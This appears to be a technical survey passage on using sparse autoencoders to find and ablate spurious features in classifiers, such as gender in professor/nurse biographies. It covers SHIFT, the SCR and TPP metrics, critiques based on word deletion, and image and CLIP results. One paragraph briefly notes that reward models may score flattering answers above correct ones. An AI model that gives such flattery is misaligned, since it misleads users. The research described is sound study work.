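### What a fair comparison needs

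Comparing a model trained with human marks to one trained without them measures the effect of the marks together with every other effect of the penalty. A control model trained with random marks can separate the two if the random marks cover as much of each example as the human marks do, and if both models use the same loss and are tuned equally carefully. If researchers know the spurious feature, they also have to decide whether random marks may cover it. Excluding it, as Herrewijnen and colleagues did with punctuation, gives the control some of the information that the human marks are supposed to provide.

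Random marks push a model to concentrate on a few arbitrary words or regions, whereas uniform marks spread its attention evenly or, with a gradient penalty, reduce its sensitivity to the whole input. If uniform marks help as much as human marks, the benefit probably comes from smoothness or less concentrated attention. Nagano and colleagues' method passed both the random-mark and uniform-mark tests on bird images.

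Neither control shows what evidence the model uses, so the comparison also needs an unguided attribution, preferably one that covers every layer. The attribution's agreement with human marks is informative only if the attribution is faithful to the model. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) warns against equating agreement with faithfulness, and found that two common attributions ranked models in the same order but gave them different scores for agreement with people.

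The choice of test data matters as much as the marks. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy, because a model that has learned to use the picture should not have to do much worse on its training data. Any method that weakens what the model learned can score better on a test set that reverses the spurious correlation. A test set that only removes the spurious feature can miss reliance that returns when the feature does, as it did for BERT. Using both kinds of test data makes it easier to tell whether a model has learned to use the core feature and whether it has stopped using the spurious one.

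## How does a person find and ablate the features behind a classifier's decisions?

A mask can only cover evidence that can be located in the input, and the signs of gender in a biography are scattered throughout the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then measured how much more often a classifier correctly identified an occupation for women than for men. Across 28 occupations, this gap was positively correlated with the share of women in the occupation, at 0.82 for a neural network trained on the full text and 0.74 for one trained without the deleted words. An annotator could also mark "husband" or the name of a women's college, but would have to find such words in every biography. A mask also can't separate gender from profession in a word like "midwifery", just as it couldn't separate colour from shape in ColorMNIST.

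Heatmaps have the same limit when the spurious evidence is a property of the right object, such as the colour of a cube whose shape should decide the label. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans, an image dataset with planted spurious features. Explanations that described each object by its properties could reveal spurious features that heatmaps could not, and feedback on those properties could correct the model. But that model was built to describe scenes in symbols. With an ordinary network, someone first has to find the concepts among its activations.

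### Why not read single neurons?

The simplest unit to inspect is a neuron, which here means one number in an activation. An early attempt, by Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, concentrated on a network's last layer. A common image network ends by computing 2,048 numbers and adding them up with a different set of weights for each class. Wong and colleagues left the rest of the network alone and refitted these weights β with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero:

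λ · [(1 − α) · ½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁]

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough for most of the original accuracy. The sparse version studied scored 72.2%, against 74.0% for the original. Participants then saw pictures representing five of the features behind an unnamed class and chose which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. They were correct 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, against 33% for guessing. Other participants judged whether the pattern behind a feature belonged to the object or its surroundings, similar to how a person judges features in SHIFT.

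Wong and colleagues also examined Debiased-BERT, a toxic comment classifier whose developers had trained it to stop treating mentions of religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of toxicity. The sparse last layer showed that the classifier still relied on identity words, but now as evidence *against* toxicity. This was not apparent from the original last layer. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had classified correctly changed its label to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original Debiased-BERT labeled the same comments non-toxic 62.2% of the time.

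But a smaller set of neurons is not necessarily easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues show two neurons that have a large effect on their classifier of professors and nurses. One is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any word in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers. The other is positive on words that start with a capital letter and negative on many words with no obvious theme. Neither pattern indicates whether the neuron helps recognise gender or profession, so a person can't tell whether to ablate it. Marks and colleagues abandoned an attempt to run SHIFT on neurons for this reason.

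Machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety also rated how interpretable neurons and SAE features were, from 0 to 100. The neurons with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 36.0, and the SAE features with the largest effects averaged 81.5. Random SAE features averaged 52.8, so the ones that matter for this task may be unusually easy to interpret. Other people might find the features harder to interpret than these researchers did.

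### Splitting an activation into features

An SAE's weighted sum of directions only approximates an activation **x**. Adding an error term **ε** for what the SAE missed makes it exact:

**x** = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **v**ᵢ + **b** + **ε**(**x**)

The directions **v**ᵢ have length 1, and the coefficients *f*ᵢ are never negative. Training minimises the size of the error plus 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients.

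Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, using about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. They trained one SAE for the numbers that first encode each token and three for each layer. One of the three covers the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and another covers the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately. The third covers the residual stream, the running total to which both steps add their results.

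Marks and colleagues report that the error accounts for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, although they measured 17% for one attention SAE. The error can matter more than its share of the variance suggests. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement, removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues therefore leave the error in place, so the model's computation is unchanged until someone ablates a feature.

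Take an activation of just two numbers, (3.0, 1.1), and suppose the SAE finds:

- a female-pronoun feature with direction (1, 0) and coefficient 2
- a nursing feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and coefficient 1
- a constant of (0.3, 0.2)

These add up to (2.9, 1.0), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). Setting the first coefficient to zero changes the activation to (1.0, 1.1). The first number stays above zero because the nursing feature, the constant and the error all contribute to it. If the error varied with the subject's gender, that variation would remain after the ablation.

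### Which features affect the decision?

Nobody can inspect every feature of every SAE, so Marks and colleagues first estimate how much each one affects the classifier. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in some measure *m* of the model's output when they replace the feature's value and let the rest of the computation run:

IE = *m*(*x*, with *a* set to *a*′) − *m*(*x*)

Here *a* is the feature's normal value on the input *x*. When researchers have a pair of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", *a*′ can be the feature's value on the second input. A biography has no paired input, so they set *a*′ to zero. For *m* they use the classifier's loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. A positive effect then means that the classifier does worse without the feature.

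Running the model once per feature would take too long. A first-order estimate uses the gradient of *m* at the feature's normal value and assumes that *m* changes at that rate all the way to zero:

IE ≈ (0 − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for all features at once. The assumption fails when the output levels off, which is also how a model can evade an input-gradient penalty. The more accurate version uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between zero and the normal value:

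IE ≈ (0 − *a*) · (1/10) Σ ∂*m*/∂*a*, at 0, 0.1*a*, 0.2*a*, … , 0.9*a*

Suppose that the score for "nurse" is 2*a* − 1 and the female-pronoun feature has the value *a* = 2. The score is 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. Without the feature, the score is −1, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The three calculations give:

| Method | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Actually setting the feature to zero | 1.26 |
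| First-order estimate | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 1.40 |

The first-order estimate is far too low because the classifier is already confident, so small changes to the feature barely affect the loss. Marks and colleagues tested the first-order estimate on real features and found it generally accurate, but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients for the experiments. This method takes more computation, partly because it can't process two features at once when one affects the other.

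They sum each feature's effects over all the words in a biography, average the sums across biographies, and keep the feature if the absolute value of that average exceeds a threshold, which was 0.1 for Pythia-70M. The remaining features and the connections between them form what they call a sparse feature circuit.

Measuring features one at a time can miss evidence that several of them share. If the example above had a second feature that also raised the score by 4, the total would be 7. Removing either feature would leave a score of 3 and raise the loss by only 0.05, which is below the threshold, while removing both would raise it by 1.31. Neither feature would appear on the list, although the classifier depends heavily on the pair.

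### The four steps of SHIFT

SHIFT stands for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts from a trained classifier, its training data and SAEs for the underlying model:

1. Compute the features with the largest indirect effects on the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero on every input.
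4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data, with those features still at zero.

In the second step, the person judges what activates the feature by reading the passages where it is most active, taken from a large collection of general text. Words where the feature's value is higher are shaded darker. The person also sees which words become more or less probable as the model's next word when the feature is ablated, to judge how it affects the output.

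One of the features that Marks and colleagues ablated is active on female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more probable. They kept another that is active on "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse". Such judgments can vary between people. In the interpretability study, raters often described a feature by its topic and overlooked its grammatical role, so they might describe a feature as "text about politics" when it responded only to plural nouns.

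Some influential features can't be judged. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, Marks and colleagues found features that were active mainly on the marker at the start of a text. These features could have large effects on the output, but the researchers left them in the model because nobody could interpret them.

The fourth step can restore accuracy when an ablated feature also carried useful evidence. In the experiments, this step changed only the classifier's final linear layer, which sits on top of the language model.

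### Professors and nurses

To build the classifier, Marks and colleagues averaged a language model's activations over all the words of a biography and trained a linear layer on the average, leaving the language model unchanged. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, while the test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession.

For Pythia-70M, the first step of SHIFT produced 67 features, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, as well as 43 of the 46 features for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE passages came from general text, so SHIFT used no additional biographies and no labels beyond those in the training set. It might therefore be able to replace group labels.

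The table gives accuracy in per cent on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the subject's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A perfect profession classifier would score 50% on "Gender".

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
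| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT + retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
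| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The original Pythia classifier mostly predicted gender, agreeing with it 87.4% of the time. Ablating the 55 features raised its profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% and its worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. Retraining then raised these to 93.1% and 89.0%, and left agreement with gender at 52.0%. SHIFT with retraining came within three points of the worst-group accuracy of the oracle, a classifier trained on balanced data with correct profession labels, without using any such data.

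The two averages also determine how the classifier did on each half of the test set. For male professors and female nurses, an answer is either right about both profession and gender or wrong about both. For female professors and male nurses, an answer that is right about one is wrong about the other. If *P* is profession accuracy and *G* is agreement with gender, accuracy is *P* + *G* − 50 on the first half and *P* − *G* + 50 on the second:

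| Pythia classifier | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT + retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Oracle | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Ablation lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the kinds of biography in the training set and raised it by 60 on the others. After retraining, accuracy on the two groups still differed by 4 points, so the classifier may still have relied slightly on gender.

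For Gemma, ablation alone did more damage. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, and worst-group accuracy reached only 50.0%. Retraining then brought profession accuracy and worst-group accuracy almost exactly to the oracle's level. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a hard case for Gemma. Many layers did equally well on the training distribution, and they used the balanced data to pick the one whose classifier generalized worst.

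### How much came from the person's judgment?

Ablating the same number of random SAE features changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control because many of those features probably had no effect to remove. In a check on 512 tokens, only between 12% and 45% of the features in each Pythia SAE were active at least once. Ablating 55 features chosen at random from the list of 67, or ablating all 67, would have been a harder test.

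The feature skyline replaces the person's judgment with gender labels from the balanced set, which SHIFT doesn't have. Marks and colleagues used these labels to find the 55 listed features that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablated them. Profession accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with human judgment, and they conclude that the person's choices were close to optimal. However, any two selections of 55 features from the 67 listed share at least 43, so similar results are not surprising. On Gemma, where any two selections share at least 40 of their 43 features, the skyline did somewhat better than SHIFT before retraining.

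On Pythia, the skyline's worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, lower than SHIFT's 76.0%. Choosing features by labels can do worse here because ranking them by their effect on gender ignores how much they contribute to recognising a profession. But the reported figures are inconsistent. The formula above gives the skyline an accuracy of 92.8% on one half of the test set and 84.2% on the other. If one of the two groups in the second half were at 62.9%, the other would have to be at 105.5%, and in the first half the discrepancy would be larger. Either the groups were not exactly equal or the figures came from different runs or samples, so the 13-point difference is weak evidence that human judgment worked better than the labels.

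The neuron skyline also used the gender labels, in this case to choose 55 neurons for Pythia and 43 for Gemma, which the researchers set to their average values. Worst-group accuracy rose to only 41.5% on Pythia and fell from 18.2% to 5.6% on Gemma. The neurons that contributed most to predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession. SAE features are therefore useful here both because people can read them and because they separate evidence about gender from evidence about profession better than neurons do.

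In concept bottleneck probing, a person lists what the classifier may use, rather than what it may not use as in SHIFT. The researchers chose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "patient", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation". They represented each biography by 20 numbers, each measuring how similar its activations were to those for one of the words, and trained a linear classifier on these numbers alone. On Gemma, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, much higher than the 50.0% for SHIFT without retraining, though SHIFT with retraining did better still. On Pythia, agreement with gender was still 60.1%, perhaps because the model's activations for words like "nurse" carry information about gender. The person must also know in advance which concepts are relevant, whereas with SHIFT they have to recognise irrelevant ones.

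The experiment only partly tests that recognition, because the researchers judged the features themselves. They had built the training set around gender and knew what they might find. Someone without this knowledge would probably have noticed gender too, since the list had so many features for pronouns and names, but a subtler spurious feature might be easier to miss. The words that mark gender are also unusually easy to find in the text, and the next section discusses whether deleting them would have worked as well.

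### Simpler and more automatic versions

SHIFT originally needed SAEs at many places in the model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that a single SAE can be enough with newer designs such as TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. In its experiments, a language model selected the interpretable features from the 50 with the largest effects. About 85% of the final improvement came in the first 10% of SAE training, so SHIFT may not need an especially well-trained SAE for a concept as common as gender.

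*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, chooses which features to ablate without a person's judgment. It trains a second classifier to predict the spurious feature, such as gender, and ablates the SAE features that contribute most to that classifier's predictions. This makes the test easy to repeat, but someone has to know what the spurious feature is and supply labels for it. A good score therefore indicates that an SAE separates gender from profession, but not that a person could have discovered the problem by inspecting its features.

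A more recent approach has a model do the inspection. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a classifier meant to detect pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The inspecting model receives a row of chest X-rays with coloured patches where one SAE feature is most active. It describes the marked structure and scores it from 0, for clear evidence of the condition, to 10, for a clearly spurious cue. A chest drain would score high, because doctors insert one to treat a pneumothorax they have already found. The prompt names drains, wires, image borders and burned-in text as examples, so part of the human judgment is already in the instructions. The instructions also allow anything outside the pneumothorax itself to count as spurious, so the model can flag cues that nobody listed.

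## How strong is the evidence that ablating features removes the reliance?

SHIFT came close to an oracle's accuracy without using any balanced biographies. But a few very common words in the biographies reveal the subject's gender, and if deleting those words works just as well, the experiment is weak evidence that SAEs are useful. In 2025, critics on the Alignment Forum tested word deletion with Pythia-70M, the smaller of the two models that Marks and colleagues used.

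They began by dividing the 55 ablated features by their place in the model. Ten came from the SAE at the embedding, where the model has turned each token into numbers but hasn't yet combined it with the tokens around it. A feature at this point can respond only to the token itself, so ablating one that is active on "she" and "her" is almost the same as deleting those words. The critics then did without SAEs altogether. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for the remaining text. The table gives accuracy in per cent on balanced data, with the original SHIFT results for comparison:

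| Correction | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, all 55 features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 features | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT + retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Words deleted, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5 | – |
| Words deleted, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The ten embedding features account for most of SHIFT's improvement before retraining, and deleting words performed almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. The task hardly needs a language model. The critics trained a classifier on a different model's embeddings after deleting the words, and it reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for an oracle trained on balanced data.

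The choice of layer matters, however. On layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier also used, deletion did slightly worse than ablation without retraining. A developer with only the biased biographies might not have known that layer 1 would generalize better.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that deleting similar words removed only part of the association with gender across 28 occupations. The two results are compatible. Words such as "husband" still reveal gender after the deletion, but professors and nurses do such different work that a classifier gains little from these weaker clues. It might use them if the two professions were harder to tell apart.

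The critics conclude that this dataset is too easy to show whether SHIFT is a good method. Ablating features deeper in the model can also reduce the reliance, since ablating the other 45 alone raised accuracy to 84%. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* reports 90% with a single SAE at layer 4, compared with 86% for an SAE at the embedding alone.

A harder test would use a spurious feature that no list of words can capture. The critics suggest testing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and may give flattering answers higher scores than correct ones. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an answer that agrees and an answer that corrects the mistake can use nearly the same words. Deleting words could not separate flattery from correctness here, but ablating features might. The critics knew of no research that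 had tried to separate concepts like these.

### Scoring ablation automatically

Inspecting dozens of features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* therefore automated SHIFT, and *SAEBench* included a version of it as a standard test called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

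SCR = (*A*(ablated) − *A*(original)) / (*A*(oracle) − *A*(original))

Each *A* is average accuracy on balanced data. An SCR of 0 means ablation didn't help, and 1 means it matched the oracle. In the 2024 experiments on professors and nurses, ablation with the layer-4 SAE raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 90%. If the oracle's accuracy is 93%, as it was for Marks and colleagues, the SCR is 31/34, or 0.91. Ablation with the embedding SAE reached 86%, which would give an SCR of 0.79. A high SCR on this pair of professions therefore requires little more than features for individual words.

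SAEBench ranks the SAE features by their contribution to a gender classifier. Each feature gets an attribution:

attribution = (**v** · **p**) × (average *f* for women − average *f* for men)

Here **v** is the feature's direction, *f* is its coefficient and **p** is the weights of the gender classifier. If **v** · **p** is 0.5 and *f* averages 2.4 in women's biographies and 0.4 in men's, the feature's attribution is 1.0. A feature that is equally active in both groups has an attribution of zero, even if **v** · **p** is large. The test ablates the features with the largest absolute attributions, usually 20 of them, because a person could still inspect that many.

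The 2024 version also had an option closer to the original SHIFT. It ranked features by their contribution to the biased classifier and used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge their relevance to the task. For each feature, the model was given five passages where the feature was active and the five words the feature made most probable, and it rated from 0 to 4 how related the feature was to each concept. It often gave related features a 0, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related.

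They refined the judge's instructions by comparing its ratings with their own on 60 examples. Afterwards, Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender. This agreement is only moderate, even though gender should be one of the easier concepts to recognise. SCR scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench dropped the judge because of its cost and possible biases.

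An SCR score doesn't always measure the correction of a real problem. In the 2024 experiments, the classifiers on Gemma-2-2B had mostly learned profession, so removing gender could not have improved them much. The researchers instead ablated *profession* and measured the improvement in predicting gender. For professors and nurses, the best result raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. This shows that the SAE can partly separate the two concepts, but nobody would want the resulting classifier. The score also uses average accuracy, so it can rise while accuracy for one group remains low.

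SCR needs data with two labels per text, such as profession and gender. A companion score, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), needs only one set of classes. It trains a classifier for each class, ablates the features most important to one of them, and compares the damage:

TPP = average drop for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

If ablating the features for "dentist" lowers accuracy on dentists by 25 points and on other professions by 2, the contribution to the targeted probe perturbation (TPP) score is 0.23. A high score should mean that each class has its own features, but SAEs trained on a randomly initialized model, which has learned nothing about professions, got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model. The spurious correlation removal (SCR) score ranked the two correctly. SAEBench cautions that the TPP comparison is unreliable because classifiers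 on the random model start from much lower accuracy.

### Which SAEs score well?

SCR scores can be very low. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated 20 features on Pythia-70M and compared one large SAE with two ways of combining eight smaller ones:

| SAEs | Professor / nurse | Architect / journalist | Surgeon / psychologist | Attorney / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
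| One large SAE | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Eight with different random starts | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Eight trained in sequence | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

Even the best score, 0.066, would raise accuracy only from 59% to about 61% if the oracle's accuracy were 93%. The much higher score of 0.91 came from a TopK SAE trained on twice as much text. One SAE may remove most of the reliance on gender and another almost none, so results for "SAEs" in general can be misleading.

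The second row of the table suggests one reason for this. SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn many similar features, so eight SAEs may contain several copies of a female-pronoun feature. Ablating 20 features then leaves some copies in place. In the third row, each SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed, which produces fewer copies.

Larger SAEs can have a similar problem. SAEBench compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, and for most designs the SCR score fell as the number of features grew. The pattern persisted when the researchers ablated more than 20 features, which counts against their initial suspicion that it arose because 20 features are a smaller fraction of a larger SAE. A more likely explanation is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Someone then has to find separate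 features for "she", women's first names and words like "mother" instead of a single feature for women.

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, had the highest SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B at the usual levels of sparsity, even though they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some other designs. Their scores generally improved with size. Their advantage over other designs did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M. The ranking of designs was stable when the researchers ablated between 5 and 50 features, but not when they ablated 500, which is far more than people would want to inspect.

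Each SAE feature has two sets of weights, one that detects the feature in an activation and one, the direction **v**, that writes it back. In ordinary training, the two can end up almost unrelated, and such features tend to be hard to interpret. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the dot product of the two sets of weights to equal 1 for every feature. On Pythia-160M, this raised SCR scores at every level of sparsity tested.

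On Gemma-2-2B, aligned SAEs did slightly worse when up to about 110 features were active per token and increasingly better above that. These results point against Brzozowski and Chung's own suggestion that alignment helps more as the SAE has to be more selective, because an SAE with more active features is less selective. Researchers usually work with 20 to 200 active features, so much of the gain lies outside the usual range.

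### How ablation falls short

A linear classifier makes it possible to write down exactly what ablation leaves behind. If the classifier has weights **w** and reads an activation **x** that the SAE has split into features, its score (leaving out the classifier's own constant) is

**w** · **x** = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (**w** · **v**ᵢ) + **w** · **b** + **w** · **ε**

Let Δ stand for the difference between the average for women and the average for otherwise similar men. The gap between their scores is then

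gap = Σᵢ Δ*f*ᵢ (**w** · **v**ᵢ) + **w** · Δ**ε**

Ablation removes only the terms for the ablated features. Suppose the gap is 4.0, with 2.9 from ablated features, 0.7 from other features and 0.4 from the error term **ε**. After ablation, a gap of 1.1 remains, so gender can still change the answer for a biography near the boundary between the professions. If the SAEs are in earlier layers, later layers can recombine what is left, so this sum no longer describes the whole effect.

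Like SHIFT, SAEBench leaves the error term in place, along with any gender information in it. Removing the error term would remove that information, but it might also remove evidence about the profession.

A better SAE can move some of the information left in the SAE's error into features that a person can inspect. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) further trained the general SAEs for Pythia-70M on 8 million tokens of text similar to five example biographies. The specialized SAEs had 908 active features on this task, compared with 602 for the general SAEs, and these features accounted for some of the variance that the general SAEs had left in the error.

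Worst-group accuracy after ablation was 88.5% with the specialized SAEs, up from 76.0% with the general ones. However, Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to choose features and separate labelled data to tune how many to ablate. Their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues reported for features chosen by human judgment, so some of the 12.5-point gain may come from the labels. After retraining, the difference was only half a point.

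In the same paper, Muhamed and colleagues directly tested the effect of missing features by repeating the ablation with only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each general SAE. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6%, and the classifier's answers still matched the subject's gender 68.2% of the time. After retraining, they matched 68.8% of the time. Ablating features from an incomplete set can therefore leave much of the reliance in place, even when gender labels are used to select them.

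It is hard to measure how many features ordinary SAEs miss, because nobody knows the full set of concepts a language model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used explained more of the variance in real activations, so they may also have found more of the features. Still, the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without having a separate feature for every concept.

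Ablation can also remove too much, because one SAE feature can mix concepts that a person would want to keep apart. SAEs are trained to use few features at a time, so when one concept nearly always implies another, the feature for the more specific concept can come to represent both. SAEBench calls this feature absorption and gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of them but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, where other features represent the first letter instead.

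Something similar could happen with "midwife", a word that suggests both a profession and a woman. The SAE might learn a midwife feature that carries both meanings and a separate female feature that does not activate on that word. Ablating only the female feature would leave some gender information in the midwife feature, while ablating both would remove good evidence that someone works in nursing.

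Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't distinguish incomplete ablation from other damage, but agreement with gender can help. These two classifiers had similar worst-group accuracy after ablation:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, one-eighth of the SAE features | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Gemma, all SAE features | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |

The Pythia classifier was still relying on gender. The Gemma classifier's predictions matched gender hardly more often than chance, so its problem was probably different. Its average accuracy on female professors and male nurses was 74.5%, so if accuracy was 50% on one group, it was 99% on the other. A gap like that would mean the classifier predicted one profession too often, "professor" if it did worse on male nurses and "nurse" if it did worse on female professors.

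Setting features to zero could cause this. If the ablated features had pushed the average biography towards "nurse", removing them would shift every score towards "professor". Setting them to their averages instead would avoid the shift, at least for a linear classifier. Retraining can also correct the shift, which fits the result on Gemma, where retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. On Pythia with the reduced SAEs, however, retraining raised it to only 57.1%.

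### Images, where there are no words to delete

The criticism of the biographies doesn't cover tests on photographs. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues train an SAE on the activations just before an image classifier's final layer. They use a small set of labelled images to calculate how strongly each SAE feature correlates with the presence of the spurious feature, then set the most correlated 1% of SAE features to zero. The final layer receives the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, and the layer's weights do not change.

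In the hardest setting, they had 50 labelled images from a single class, for example 25 waterbirds on water and 25 on land. They compared this with two methods that had 25 images from each of the four groups. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on balanced data, and subsampling trains on equal numbers from every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Network and images | Original | SAE features muted (50 labels) | Reweighting (100 labels) | Subsampling (100 labels) |
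|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin lesions | 33.5 | 74.3 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 81.8 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 53.1 |

The 41-point gain on skin lesions with ResNet50 is impressive for so few labels. The worst group is cancers photographed with a coloured patch, which make up only 0.5% of the malignant images in this version of the dataset. Muting helped less on AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and more labels did not close the gap. With 200 images per group, muting reached only 50.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.1% for subsampling. AlexNet's SAE may not have separated birds from backgrounds well enough for any choice of features to work.

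Accuracy rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues muted the first features, then hardly changed until they had muted over 70% of them. This suggests that the evidence about the lesion or the bird was mostly in the features least correlated with the spurious feature. Many of the muted features may also have been rarely active, so muting them made no difference.

Results were much weaker for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on the same kind of bird photographs. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) ablated SAE features that were more active when the spurious feature was present. They used validation data to choose how large this difference had to be, requiring good overall accuracy as well as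 good worst-group accuracy.

Ablating SAE features in CLIP raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 22.4% to 24.6%, and at seven of the twelve layers it had no effect. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender and blond hair was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. When Joseph and colleagues allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% in accuracy, it reached 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. In the stricter setting, ablating CLIP's own neurons had no effect on Waterbirds and raised accuracy on CelebA by about one point at most. The SAE therefore helped, but CLIP still misclassified most of the worst group of birds.

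Ablation worked best at an early layer for Waterbirds and at middle layers for CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse feature, such as a background, may be easiest to separate before later layers mix it with other features, while a localized one, such as blond hair, may be easier to separate later.

Ablation also made CLIP more accurate under typographic attacks, in which a misleading word such as "tiger" is written on a picture of something else. CLIP often classifies the picture by that word. Ablating 495 features, about 1% of the SAE's features, raised accuracy on three sets of attacked pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.7 points. The gains were similar to those from an existing defence that adds a learned token to the text, and combining the two gave the highest accuracy on the third set, 88%.

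### Are SAEs worth using here?

Doubts about SAEs extend beyond spurious features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the model's activations) did better and required little compute. In 2025 the team announced that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this result.

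This result is only indirect evidence about ablation, because the probe learned from examples labelled for harmful intent, while the biased biographies have no labels that separate gender from profession.

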